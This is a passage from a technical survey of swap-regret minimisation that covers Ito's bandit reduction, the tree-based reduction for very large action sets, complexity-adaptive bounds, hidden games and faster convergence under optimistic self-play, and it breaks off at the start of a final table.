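Ito's second result removes the remaining logarithm and avoids the mismatch between distributions altogether. The master computes pₜ from N base learners exactly as in Blum and Mansour's reduction, but updates only one of them in each round. Once it has pₜ, three steps remain:

1. The master draws a base learner j from pₜ.
2. The master draws an action k from row j of Qₜ and plays it.
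3. The master passes the feedback, without scaling, to base learner j. The other base learners do not change.

The master actually carries out the two-stage draw, so a base learner receives feedback only on actions drawn from its own distribution. Any bandit algorithm with an ordinary external-regret guarantee can therefore serve as the base learner.

The proof uses the fact that j and k have the same distribution, pₜ. For a fixed function F, the expected loss of F(k) is therefore equal to the expected loss of F(j). This means that the master's expected regret against F is the expected value of

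Σₜ (ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(F(j)))

Now group the rounds by the base learner that the master drew. In base learner j's rounds, the comparison is always with the same action, F(j), so the sum over those rounds is base learner j's external regret against that action. If r(n) bounds a base learner's expected external regret after n rounds, and the master draws base learner j in mⱼ rounds, the swap regret is at most the expected value of r(m₁) + … + r(m_N). The mⱼ add up to T. For a concave bound such as a square root, the sum is largest when they are all equal, which gives

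Swap regret ≤ N · r(T/N)

Under full information, r(n) is of order √(n log N), so the swap regret is of order √(TN log N), as before. For bandit feedback, Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck have an algorithm with external regret of order √(nN). Each of the N base learners then has regret of order √T, so the total swap regret is of order N√T.

In the full-information case, the reduction reaches the optimal rate without base learners whose regret bounds depend on the size of their losses. It also uses one base-learner update per round instead of N. This saves little time when the base learner is exponential weights, because computing the fixed point takes most of the time, but it can matter when each update is slow.

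Ignoring constant factors, 100 actions and a target of ε = 0.1 would require 460 million rounds by Blum and Mansour's bandit bound, 4.6 million by Stoltz's and 1 million by Ito's. The lower bound of order √(TN log N), which comes from the full-information setting, corresponds to 46,000 rounds. Nobody has found a way to raise it by using the fact that bandit feedback is limited. Ito leaves this gap, a factor of √(N/log N) in the regret, as an open question. The comparison of known bounds in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2026) lists no improvement on N√T for large T. For constant ε, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* reduces the number of rounds to order N, up to logarithmic factors.

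The upper and lower bounds also apply to slightly different quantities. Ito's bandit guarantee bounds the expected regret against each function F separately. The lower bounds apply to the expected regret against the best F for the actual play, which is at least as large because that F is chosen after the random outcomes are known. Kontogiannis and colleagues note the same distinction when they compare bandit algorithms.

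### Bounds that adapt to the deviation

The lower bounds concern the worst function F. A learner can have much lower regret against simple functions, and two 2025 papers give full-information algorithms whose guarantees depend on how complex F is.

Lu, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Sparsity-Based Interpolation of External, Internal and Swap Regret*, measure complexity with two counts: the number of actions that F leaves alone, and the largest number of actions that F sends to the same place. In the notation of Hait and colleagues, the complexity is

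c(F) = min{N − (actions left alone), N − (actions sent to the same place) + 1}

A constant function has complexity 1, since it sends all N actions to the same place. A function that changes only one action also has complexity 1, because it leaves the other N − 1 alone. A function that moves every action, and no two to the same place, has complexity N. Other functions lie in between. With 100 actions, a function that sends 97 of them to action 1 and the other three elsewhere has complexity at most 4.

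Lu and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(c(F)T) against every F at once, up to logarithmic factors. It therefore comes close to the best known bounds for external, internal and swap regret without being tuned for any one of them.

The difficulty is that Blum and Mansour's reduction learns the N² entries of a matrix separately. A constant function is simple to describe, but its matrix has a 1 in the same column of every row, so the reduction must learn N separate entries. Lu and colleagues instead describe matrices with patterns based on the Haar wavelet, a signal-processing tool that represents data by broad averages and local differences. A matrix with identical rows then needs few patterns, and so does one close to the identity after suitable preparation. Their algorithm combines this description with an online learning method that has lower regret when few patterns are needed.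 Its running time and memory are of the same order as those of Blum and Mansour's reduction.

Hait and colleagues use the unequal starting weights described earlier to get a bound of order √(c(F)T log N). This is smaller than Lu and colleagues' bound of √(c(F)(T + N)(log N)³) by at least a factor of log N. Hait and colleagues give a second algorithm, which replaces the copies of Blum and Mansour's reduction with copies of a version of exponential weights that computes sums over all the functions efficiently.

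For every F, the learner's total loss is at most the loss it would have had after applying F, plus the regret bound for F. The best guarantee can therefore come from a function that reduces the loss less but has a smaller regret bound. With 100 actions and a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the bound √(c(F)T ln N) is about 21,500 for a function of complexity 100 and about 4,800 for one of complexity 5. The simple function then gives the stronger guarantee unless the complex one reduces the loss by at least 16,700 more.

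The worst-case rate stays the same, because some functions have complexity N. The table lists the bounds, omitting constant factors.

| Feedback | Result | Swap regret | Computing time or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Upper bound, Blum and Mansour | √(TN log N) | Polynomial |
| Full | Upper bound, Ito | √(TN log N) | Polynomial, one base-learner update per round |
| Full | Upper bound, Lu and colleagues | √(c(F)(T + N)(log N)³) against each F | Polynomial |
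| Full | Upper bound, Hait and colleagues | √(c(F)T log N) against each F | Polynomial |
| Bandit | Upper bound, Blum and Mansour | N√(TN log N) | Polynomial |
| Bandit | Upper bound, Stoltz | N√(T log N) | Exponential |
| Bandit | Upper bound, Ito | N√T | Polynomial |
| Either | Lower bound, Blum and Mansour | √(TN) | Adaptive adversary, realised actions, N ≤ T ≤ e^(N/288)/√N |
| Full | Lower bound, Gerchinovitz | √(TN) | Losses fixed in advance, distributions, T at least of order N⁵ |
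| Either | Lower bound, Ito | √(TN log N) | Adaptive adversary, realised actions, N ≥ 2⁶⁴, 4N log N ≤ T ≤ N^(3/2)/(256 log N) |

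## A later reduction for very large action sets

With a million actions and a target of ε = 0.1, exponential weights needs about 700 rounds to reach low external regret. Blum and Mansour's reduction needs about 690 million rounds to reach low swap regret, and it updates a matrix with 10¹² entries in every round. Blum and Mansour asked whether a learner that plays distributions could reach low swap regret in fewer rounds than there are actions.

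In 2023 two groups independently found a reduction that can handle very large action sets, as long as ε is not too small. The number of rounds grows only like a power of log N, but the power itself grows with 1/ε. Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich describe the reduction in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. Both papers appeared at the 2024 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing.

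### The construction

The master again runs many copies of an external-regret algorithm, this time arranged in a tree. The tree has depth d and M branches at each node, so it has Mᵈ leaves, one for each round of the game. Level 0 has one base learner, which is active throughout. Level i has Mⁱ base learners that take turns, each active for Mᵈ⁻ⁱ rounds. In each round, d base learners are active, one on each level from 0 to d − 1.

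1. The master plays the plain average of the distributions that the d active base learners currently hold.
2. It sees the loss vector and adds it to a running total.
3. A base learner on level i keeps its distribution for Mᵈ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ rounds. It then receives the average loss vector over those rounds and computes a new distribution.
4. After M such periods its turn ends, and the next base learner on that level starts with no record of earlier losses.

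The lowest level therefore updates every round, the level above it every M rounds, the next every M² rounds, and so on. On average, at most two base learners update per round, so the computation per round is of order N. For each active base learner, the master stores a distribution over the N actions and a loss total for each action. With a million actions and a depth of 12, that is about 24 million numbers.

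### A tree with nine rounds

If each third of the game lasts three rounds, the losses of A, B and C in the three-action example from the first section are (1/6, 1/3, 1) in rounds 1 to 3, (1/3, 1/6, 1) in rounds 4 to 6, and (1/3, 1/6, 0) in rounds 7 to 9. A tree with M = 3 and d = 2 has one slow base learner, which updates after rounds 3 and 6, and three fast ones, each of which runs for three rounds and updates after every round.

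All of them run exponential weights and multiply an action's weight by 64 to the power of minus its loss. A loss of 1/6 halves the weight, a loss of 1/3 quarters it, and a loss of 1 divides it by 64. (This learning rate is larger than the theory recommends, so that nine rounds are enough to see the effect.)

| Round | Slow base learner | Fast base learner | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
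| 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) | (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.80, 0.20, 0.00) | (0.57, 0.27, 0.17) |
| 4 | (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) |
| 5 | (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) | (0.33, 0.65, 0.02) | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) |
| 6 | (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) | (0.20, 0.80, 0.00) | (0.43, 0.56, 0.01) |
| 7 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.42, 0.42, 0.17) |
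| 8 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) | (0.32, 0.39, 0.29) |
| 9 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.05, 0.19, 0.76) | (0.27, 0.34, 0.38) |

The slow base learner behaves like ordinary exponential weights and gives C almost no probability in the last three rounds. The third fast base learner starts in round 7 with no record of C's earlier losses and has moved 0.76 of its probability to C by round 9.

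### Why the swap regret is small

Let aᵢ be the average loss per round of the base learners on level i. For comparison, divide the game into blocks of Mᵈ⁻ⁱ rounds, find the best single action in each block, and let bᵢ be the average loss per round of these best actions. So b₀ is the average loss of the best single action over the whole game, and b_d is the average loss of a player who chooses the best action in every round.

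Each base learner on level i is active for one block of Mᵈ⁻ⁱ rounds. If R bounds each learner's average external regret over its M updates, then aᵢ − bᵢ ≤ R.

Now apply a function F to everything the learner played. A base learner on level i holds one distribution for Mᵈ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ rounds at a time, and F turns it into another distribution that is also constant over those rounds. No constant distribution can beat the best single action in the block, so F cannot bring the average loss of level i below bᵢ₊₁. The master plays the average of the d levels and expected loss is linear, so its average swap regret is at most

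(1/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ₊₁) = (1/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) + (b₀ − b_d)/d ≤ R + 1/d

The middle step adds and subtracts bᵢ in each term, after which the differences bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁ telescope. The last step holds because losses lie between 0 and 1.

In the nine-round example, a₀ is 0.347, a₁ is 0.243, b₀ is 2/9, and b₁ and b₂ are both 1/9. The proof bounds the average swap regret by ((0.347 − 0.111) + (0.243 − 0.111))/2, or about 0.18, and the actual value is 0.07. Most of that regret comes from probability placed on C in the early rounds, which would have done better on B.

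A single level would not be enough. If losses are coin tosses, the best action in each round does far better than any action over a long block, so the proof gives a poor bound for the lowest level. But the gaps between successive levels add up to at most 1, so an adversary can't make them all large, and their average over d levels is at most 1/d.

The bound assumes that T is a power of M, but only for convenience. Dagan and colleagues prove a bound of R + 3/d for any T between Mᵈ⁻¹ and Mᵈ.

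### Why there is no fixed point to solve for

In the classical reductions, base learners propose replacements for actions, and the master needs a stationary distribution so that its own loss equals the loss after the replacements. Here the base learners propose distributions to play, and the master plays their average. Its loss is the average of theirs without any further condition. Functions from actions to actions appear only in the proof, where the slow clocks limit what any of them can gain. (Zhang and colleagues' view of the method as computing fixed points in expectation reconciles this with Hazan and Kale's equivalence.)

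The proof depends on the number of actions only through R, so the reduction also applies to infinite action sets if some algorithm has low external regret on them. A finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force in online prediction, is sufficient for this. Dagan and colleagues deduce that games with a finite Littlestone dimension have ε-correlated equilibria for every ε > 0. Before that, nobody knew whether these equilibria always existed.

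### How many rounds it takes

With exponential weights as the base learner, R is at most √(ln N / (2M)). A target of ε then requires a depth d greater than 1/ε and

M = ln N / (2(ε − 1/d)²), T = Mᵈ

Peng and Rubinstein set d = 2/ε and use a slightly weaker bound on R, which gives (16 ln N / ε²)^(2/ε) rounds. This is (log N)^(Õ(1/ε)), where the tilde hides factors logarithmic in 1/ε. The table uses the best depth for each ε and compares the result with the N ln N / (2ε²) rounds of Blum and Mansour's reduction.

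| ε | Actions | Blum and Mansour | Tree reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 2 million |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 28 million | 15 million |
| 0.5 | 1 billion | 41 billion | 52 million |
| 0.25 | 1 billion | 170 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 10⁵⁵ |

For a target average swap regret of ε = 0.5, the tree reduction needs fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's reduction once N exceeds about 500,000. The crossover is near 10¹⁷ actions for ε = 0.25 and near 10⁶¹ for ε = 0.1. A target of 0.5 is very loose when losses lie between 0 and 1, so Blum and Mansour's reduction is almost always the better choice for games whose payoff tables fit on a computer. The tree reduction matters for action sets too large to list, such as the strategies of a sequential game, and for questions about how the number of rounds grows.

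### The lower bound

When N is huge, the exponential dependence on 1/ε is nearly unavoidable. Peng and Rubinstein construct an oblivious adversary that forces every learner to have an expected swap regret of at least order

min{T / log T, √(N^(1−o(1)) T)}

where the exponent 1 − o(1) approaches 1 as N grows. As long as T stays somewhat below N, the first term is the smaller one. The average regret is then at least of order 1/log T, and bringing it down to ε takes a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε.

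The adversary also uses a tree, with two actions at each leaf. Each node has K branches and the tree has L levels, so N = 2Kᴸ. The adversary visits the leaves from left to right and spends the same small number of rounds at each. Actions at leaves it has passed get the highest loss for the rest of the game. The two actions at the current leaf have the lowest losses, and one of them, chosen at random, is slightly better than the other. Actions at later leaves have losses in between, with lower losses at leaves closer to the current one in the tree. Each time the adversary finishes one of a node's branches, with probability 1/(2K) it skips the node's remaining branches and treats their actions as passed.

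A learner that often plays passed actions has large external regret. If it plays only at the current leaf, it has too few rounds to learn which of the two actions there is better. If it plays actions further ahead, each loses more than some nearer action, by an amount of order 1/L. Without the skips, the learner could cancel this regret by playing the same action again once the adversary reached its leaf, since the nearer action would then have the highest loss. The learner cannot foresee a skip, and skips happen often enough to prevent this. In all three cases the average regret is at least of order 1/L for fixed K, and L grows like log N.

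Dagan and colleagues have a different construction with a weaker exponent. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) restates the bound of Dagan and colleagues before extending it to sequential games. In the restated version, if T is less than N/4, some oblivious adversary forces an average swap regret of at least order 1/(log T)⁵.

The tree reduction's upper bound on the number of rounds grows as log N raised to a power of order 1/ε, while the lower bound is exponential in 1/ε alone. For a fixed ε, these bounds leave open whether the number of rounds must grow with a high power of log N.

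If the payoffs have more structure, a learner can avoid both a number of rounds polynomial in N and one exponential in 1/ε. In *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) consider games in which each action corresponds to a vector of k numbers and the payoff is the inner product of the two players' vectors. Their algorithm runs Blum and Mansour's reduction on a finite grid of points in the k-dimensional space. It needs about (1/ε)^((k+3)/2) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, however many actions there are. For example, if a learner has a million actions and the opponent has only three, then k = 3 and the number of rounds grows like 1/ε³.

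### Realised actions and distributions again

The tree reduction appears to contradict Ito's lower bound of order √(TN log N). When T is 4N log N, Ito's bound keeps the average swap regret above a fixed constant however large N is, while the tree reduction's upper bound tends to zero as N grows.

But Ito's bound applies to realised actions, whereas the tree reduction's applies to distributions. The difference between the two measures is greatest when there are more actions than rounds. Suppose a learner plays a million actions uniformly at random for 10,000 rounds, with losses set by fair coin tosses. It draws nearly every action at most once. Each drawn action that had loss 1 has a replacement with loss 0 in that round, so the realised swap regret is nearly 0.5 per round. When regret is measured on the distributions, all the actions have the same best replacement, and the swap regret is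 only about 0.024 per round.

A learner that samples its actions still has low expected regret against any F fixed in advance, but not against the F that best fits the sampled actions. This restriction doesn't matter when computing an equilibrium, because the computation can use the learner's distributions directly.

Lower bounds that do concern distributions are also consistent with the tree reduction. Gerchinovitz's lower bound applies only when T is at least of order N⁵, and the average regret it forces there is at most of order 1/N². The tree reduction would need far more than N⁵ rounds to reach average regret that low.

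### Consequences for normal-form games

If every player uses the tree reduction, average play is an ε-correlated equilibrium under the strict definition of approximation after (log N)^(Õ(1/ε)) rounds. Under the weaker definition, which lets a player replace only one action, the problem is trivial for large N. If everyone plays uniformly at random, each action has probability 1/N, so a player gains at most 1/N by replacing one.

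The small number of rounds leads to several results for constant ε, including one about communication. Suppose two players each know only their own payoffs and want to find an ε-correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages. Simulating Blum and Mansour's algorithm takes on the order of N log² N bits. In Peng and Rubinstein's protocol, only the first player runs the tree reduction. In each round, this player sends a sample of order log² N / ε³ actions drawn from their current distribution, because sending the whole distribution would take at least N bits. The second player replies with a best response to the sample. Every reply is close to the best possible against the first player's distribution in that round, so no function F could improve the second player's actions by much. The protocol uses (log N)^(O(1/ε)) bits in total.

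Sampling also reduces the number of payoffs an algorithm has to look up. In a two-player game, earlier methods needed on the order of N² entries of the payoff table, which is all of them, while the new one needs N(log N)^(O(1/ε)). For Nash equilibrium, Mika Göös and Aviad Rubinstein had shown that even the amount of communication between the players must be almost quadratic in N for some constant ε. Together, these results were the first to prove that an approximate correlated equilibrium takes fewer queries to find than an approximate Nash equilibrium.

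The equilibria are also simple to describe. The players randomise independently in each round, so average play over T rounds is a mixture of T product distributions. An algorithm that needs fewer rounds therefore finds an equilibrium with fewer components. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* reduces the number of components to polylogarithmic in N, from about N for the best earlier efficient method.

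With bandit feedback, Dagan and colleagues give each leaf of the tree N rounds instead of one. In every round the master picks one of the d levels at random, draws an action from that level's current distribution, and stores the observed payoff for that level's base learner. The base learner updates only at the end of its period, when it has enough samples to estimate each action's average payoff. The average swap regret falls to ε after N(log N / ε)^(O(1/ε)) rounds. Any bandit learner needs on the order of N rounds even to achieve low external regret, so for constant ε this bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It applies to realised actions, and the proof assumes an oblivious adversary, though the paper states that the result extends to adaptive ones. For small ε, Ito's bound of N²/ε² rounds is still better.

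### Hidden games

A learner may have a very large action set in which only a small fraction of the actions are worth playing. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, give the example of AI debate, where an action is a whole argument and most strings of words are not coherent arguments. In their model, r of the N actions are relevant, but the learner does not know which. Whatever the opponent does, each relevant action gives a reward of at least 1 and every other action gives a reward of at most ρ, for some ρ below 1.

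The later reduction runs Blum and Mansour's reduction on a small set S of actions that grows during play. S starts with one arbitrary action. For each action i in S, the learner looks for the best replacement for i among all N actions, given the rounds played since S last changed. If the replacement is not in S, the learner adds it and restarts Blum and Mansour's reduction on the larger set. The learner finds replacements by calling an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns the best action against a given history, instead of going through all N actions. The time per round then depends on T but not on N.

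The best replacement is always a relevant action, because every relevant action has a higher payoff than every irrelevant one. S can therefore grow at most r times. While S stays the same, it contains the best replacement for each of its actions, so low swap regret within S means low swap regret over all N actions. There are at most r runs, each with swap regret of order √(Tr log r), and Buzaglo and colleagues state a total of order √(Tr³ log r). Ignoring constant factors, this gives about 230,000 rounds for 10 relevant actions and ε = 0.1, regardless of N. By the same calculation, Blum and Mansour's reduction would need 1.4 billion rounds for a million actions.

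The argument works only if the learner keeps looking for replacements throughout the game. As printed, the algorithm adds actions only in about the first log T rounds, and the proof does not cover the rounds after the last addition. If one relevant action is best at first and another becomes better later, the second might never enter S, and the swap regret could then grow linearly with T. A learner that checks in every round avoids this, and S still grows at most r times.

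A second algorithm also covers games with no hidden set. It mixes two matrices, one from Blum and Mansour's reduction on S and one that sends all probability to the action proposed by an external-regret learner over all N actions. It then plays an approximate fixed point of the mixture. Its external regret is of order √(T log N) in every game, and Buzaglo and colleagues state the same swap-regret bound as before for games with a hidden set.

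The model's main assumption is strong: every relevant action strictly dominates every irrelevant one. This rules out actions that are usually poor but occasionally the best reply. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive outside settings like debate, and they have not yet tested the method on language models.

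## Faster convergence when every player uses the reductions

Against an adversary, no learner can keep its regret below order √T. The losses are less adversarial when all the players of a game run the same kind of algorithm. A player's loss vector then depends only on the other players' distributions, and if these change slowly, the last loss vector is a good guess at the next one. Players who use this guess can reduce their swap regret from order √T to order log T or less, so their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium at a rate close to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

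### Optimistic updates

Optimistic exponential weights, which builds on work by Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan, counts the latest loss twice, using the second copy as a prediction of the next loss. After the next round, the learner replaces the prediction with the true loss. The learner therefore multiplies the probability of each action i by exp(−η(2ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ₋₁(i))) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

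The regret then depends on how wrong the predictions are. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, use the bound

External regret ≤ (2 ln N)/η + η Σₜ ‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖² − (1/4η) Σₜ ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖²

For losses, ‖·‖ is the largest absolute change in any entry, and for distributions it is the sum of the absolute changes. When the losses change little between rounds, the middle sum is small and the learner can use a larger η, which reduces the first term. The last term is negative, so the bound is lower when the learner's distribution changes a lot between rounds.

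In a game with n players, a player's loss vector changes by no more than the total movement of the other players' distributions. If each player's distribution moves by order η per round, the middle term is at most of order η × (nη)² × T. Choosing η to balance this against the first term gives regret of order T^(1/4). Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues proved this rate for external regret in 2015.

Faster convergence requires the prediction. Chen and Peng prove that if two players use ordinary exponential weights, then for every learning rate there is a game with two actions per player in which at least one player's regret reaches order √T. For intermediate learning rates, the game is matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The players drift towards nearly pure strategies and then change them so slowly that one player keeps losing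 for order √T consecutive rounds.

### Why the stationary distribution is an obstacle

With optimistic exponential weights as the base learner in Blum and Mansour's reduction, each row of the matrix Q changes by order η per round. But the player plays the stationary distribution p, and a small change in Q can cause a large change in p. For example, if a two-action chain leaves action 1 with probability 0.0009 and action 2 with probability 0.0001, its stationary distribution is (0.1, 0.9). Exchanging the two probabilities changes each entry of Q by only 0.0008, but the stationary distribution becomes (0.9, 0.1).

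Such a jump would spoil the other players' predictions. It would also spoil those of the player's own base learners, because base learner i receives the scaled losses pₜ(i)ℓₜ.

Chen and Peng get around this with the Markov chain tree theorem's formula for p. In a directed tree on the actions with root j, every action other than j has one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows always leads to j. The tree's weight is the product of the entries of Q along its arrows. By the theorem, p(j) is proportional to the total weight of all the trees with root j.

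Three actions have nine such trees. In the worked round for the pair method, the probabilities of moving between actions were 0.2 for 1→2, 0.1 for 1→3, 0.1 for 2→1, 0.2 for 2→3, 0.2 for 3→1 and 0.2 for 3→2. The trees are then:

| Root | Arrows | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2→1, 3→1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2→3, 3→1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3→2, 2→1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1→2, 3→2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
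| 2 | 1→3, 3→2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 3→1, 1→2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1→3, 2→3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1→2, 2→3 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2→1, 1→3 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Adding the shares for each root gives (0.32, 0.40, 0.28), the same distribution as solving the linear equations.

Each tree uses at most one entry from each row of Q. So if every entry in row i changes by a factor of at most 1 ± δᵢ, the weight of a tree changes by at most the product of these factors. Chen and Peng deduce that p moves by at most 8 Σᵢ δᵢ. So p is stable as long as the entries change by small factors, even if some entries are tiny. In the two-action example, the entries changed by a factor of nine. Optimistic exponential weights with η = 0.01 would need more than 70 rounds to change them that much.

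The scaling in Blum and Mansour's reduction also limits how far p moves. It keeps base learner i's losses to at most pₜ(i), so δᵢ is at most η times a weighted sum of action i's probabilities in the last two rounds. Each round's probabilities sum to 1 over the actions, so the δᵢ add up to at most 6η and p moves by at most 48η per round, however many actions there are.

Each player's swap regret is then of order √n (N log N)^(3/4) T^(1/4), and the equilibrium error falls as T^(−3/4). Two players need on the order of N log N / ε^(4/3) rounds to reach an ε-correlated equilibrium, compared with N log N / ε² before.

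Chen and Peng also analyse an optimistic version of the method that uses all Nᴺ functions as experts, and obtain a bound with N^(5/4) in place of N^(3/4). The difference comes from the proof, because the two methods play identical distributions at the same learning rate, as they do with ordinary exponential weights. The smaller bound therefore applies to both.

### The pair method as learning over trees

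Anagnostides and colleagues use the tree theorem to rewrite the pair method without a fixed point. They imagine an exponential-weights learner whose options are the N^(N−1) directed trees. In each round it plays action j with the total probability of the trees rooted at j. The loss of an arrow i→j is pₜ(i)(ℓₜ(j) − ℓₜ(i)), the change in loss from moving i's probability to j. The loss of a tree is the sum of the losses of its arrows.

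This learner plays the same distribution as the pair method in every round. Exponential weights turns sums of losses into products of factors, so the factor for a tree is the product of the factors for its pairs. If the tree weights are proportional to the products of the pair weights before an update, they remain so afterwards. Rescaling the pair weights preserves this proportionality because every tree has exactly N − 1 arrows, so every product changes by the same factor. Both learners start with uniform weights, so the proportionality holds in every round, and the tree theorem then implies that their distributions agree. The same argument covers the optimistic update.

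In the worked round, the losses were (1, 0, 0.5). The arrows 1→2 and 3→2 have losses of −0.32 and −0.14, so the tree containing both has a loss of −0.46. With η = 0.5, its weight is multiplied by about 1.26. The tree with arrows 2→1 and 3→1 has a loss of 0.54, so its weight is multiplied by about 0.76. After updating all nine trees and adding up the shares for each root, the learner plays (0.26, 0.46, 0.28), as the pair method did.

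The tree learner is useful only in proofs, since there are already a billion trees with ten actions. It expresses p as a linear function of the output of an ordinary external-regret learner, so results on how smoothly such learners' outputs change from round to round extend to the pair method.

### Polylogarithmic regret

In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich proved that optimistic exponential weights has external regret of order log⁴T in self-play, ignoring the dependence on the game. The T^(1/4) argument uses only the fact that losses change little from one round to the next. Their proof also shows that the changes themselves change slowly, and so on for about log T levels.

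The proof is by induction on the level. A player's distribution depends on the sum of past losses, and each round adds the latest loss to that sum, so a bound on the losses at one level gives a bound on the distributions at the next. The other players' losses depend on these distributions, so they satisfy a similar bound.

Anagnostides and colleagues extend this argument to both reductions. The tree learner makes this possible for the pair method, and each player's internal regret is of order n log N log⁴T. Blum and Mansour's reduction needs a different proof, which bounds how much p changes with the logarithms of the entries of Q. It uses logarithms because p can change abruptly with the entries themselves when they are close to zero. The resulting swap regret is of order nN⁴ log N log⁴T.

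These bounds reverse the usual ranking of the two reductions for swap regret. The pair method's internal-regret bound implies swap regret of order nN log N log⁴T, a factor of N³ smaller than the bound for Blum and Mansour's reduction. The reversal may only reflect the proofs, since Anagnostides and colleagues know of no lower bound on how swap regret depends on N in self-play.

The improvement over √T also takes a long time to appear. Even ignoring constants, (ln T)⁴ is larger than √T until T reaches about 2 × 10¹¹.

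### A logarithmic barrier

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, reduce the swap regret to order nN^(5/2) log T with a much simpler proof. They keep Blum and Mansour's reduction and the optimistic prediction but replace exponential weights. Each base learner chooses the distribution q that minimises

η × (total loss of q so far, plus its predicted loss) + Σᵢ ln(1/q(i))

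The second term is a logarithmic barrier, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. With this barrier, the negative term in each base learner's regret bound measures relative changes, so moving a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as moving it from 0.1 to 0.2. The tree theorem needs exactly this kind of control. It implies that the squared movement of p is at most 64N times the sum of the squared relative changes in the rows of Q. The negative terms of the base learners therefore combine into a negative term for the movement of p:

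Swap regret ≤ (2N² ln T)/η + 4η Σₜ ‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖² − (1/(2048Nη)) Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖²

We now add these bounds over all the players. The changes in one player's losses come from the movement of the other players, so if η is of order 1/(n√N), the negative terms are at least twice as large as the middle terms. The total swap regret is then at most a multiple of log T minus a multiple of the total squared movement.

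But no player's swap regret can be negative, because F can be the identity map. The total squared movement is therefore at most of order log T. Each player's losses change correspondingly little, and substituting this into the single-player bound gives the result. The argument fails for external regret, which can be negative, so one player's negative regret could cancel another's large regret in the sum.

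The players' strategies do not necessarily converge. In an experiment on a variant of Shapley's game, they appeared to keep cycling and remained far from a Nash equilibrium, but they changed more and more slowly.

The constants are large. With two players, ten actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is about 243,000 ln T, which is smaller than the adversarial bound for exponential weights only after about 10¹² rounds. The constants were not optimised, so the bound gives little indication of how soon the faster rate appears in practice.

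The fixed point also has to be more accurate than before. Averaging L iterates can add T/L to the regret. To keep this below log T, a player would need about T/log T iterates per round, so solving the linear system exactly is better.

### Protection against adversaries and unknown payoffs

The learning rates that work well in self-play are too high against an adversary, who can make every prediction wrong. The methods therefore need a way to detect when the losses are less predictable than they would be in self-play.

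In Chen and Peng's algorithm, each player tracks the total squared change in its losses and distributions. Whenever the total passes a threshold, the player doubles the threshold and restarts, with a lower learning rate if necessary. Each player restarts at most O(log T) times. Against an adversary, the swap regret is of order √(TN log N) · log T for large T. In self-play, the restarts increase the swap regret bound by a factor of log T.

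For the pair method, Anagnostides and colleagues have the player adjust its learning rate if the bound predicted for self-play fails. The internal regret then exceeds that bound by at most order √(T log N). The barrier method uses a similar test. If everyone follows the method, a player's losses vary by only a limited amount, so greater variation proves that someone has deviated. A player who detects this switches to Blum and Mansour's reduction with ordinary exponential weights, which adds at most 2√(TN ln N) + 2 to the swap regret.

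In *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024) consider cases between self-play and a full adversary, in which players sometimes deviate from their algorithms or observe corrupted payoffs. They give each base learner in Blum and Mansour's reduction its own learning rate, which adapts to the losses that learner has received. Without corruption, the swap regret is still of order nN^(5/2) log T, and the effect of corruption grows only with the square root of its total amount.

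All these methods assume that players know the range of their payoffs. For players who don't, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) obtain swap regret of order Un^(3/2)N^(5/2) log T, where U is the largest absolute payoff. Their method is also scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive constant leaves play unchanged.

The method keeps a running estimate of the payoff scale. When the largest payoff in a round is at least twice the estimate, the players double the estimate as many times as needed and shrink that round's payoffs by the same factor before passing them to the base learners. This clipping keeps a sudden large payoff from destabilising the stationary distribution. Early jumps happen while payoffs are still small, so the total regret added by all the jumps depends on U but not on how small the first payoffs were.

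The bound has an extra factor of √n, and the players can no longer learn independently. They must share information about their payoffs, because the learning rate depends on how much every player's payoffs have changed and the estimate of the scale uses the largest payoff of any player. The method is also not robust to corrupted payoffs. Robustness would require separate learning rates for the base learners, which Tsuchiya and colleagues found difficult to set without knowing the scale.

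The table leaves out constant factors.

| Method | Regret in self-play | Type | Protection |
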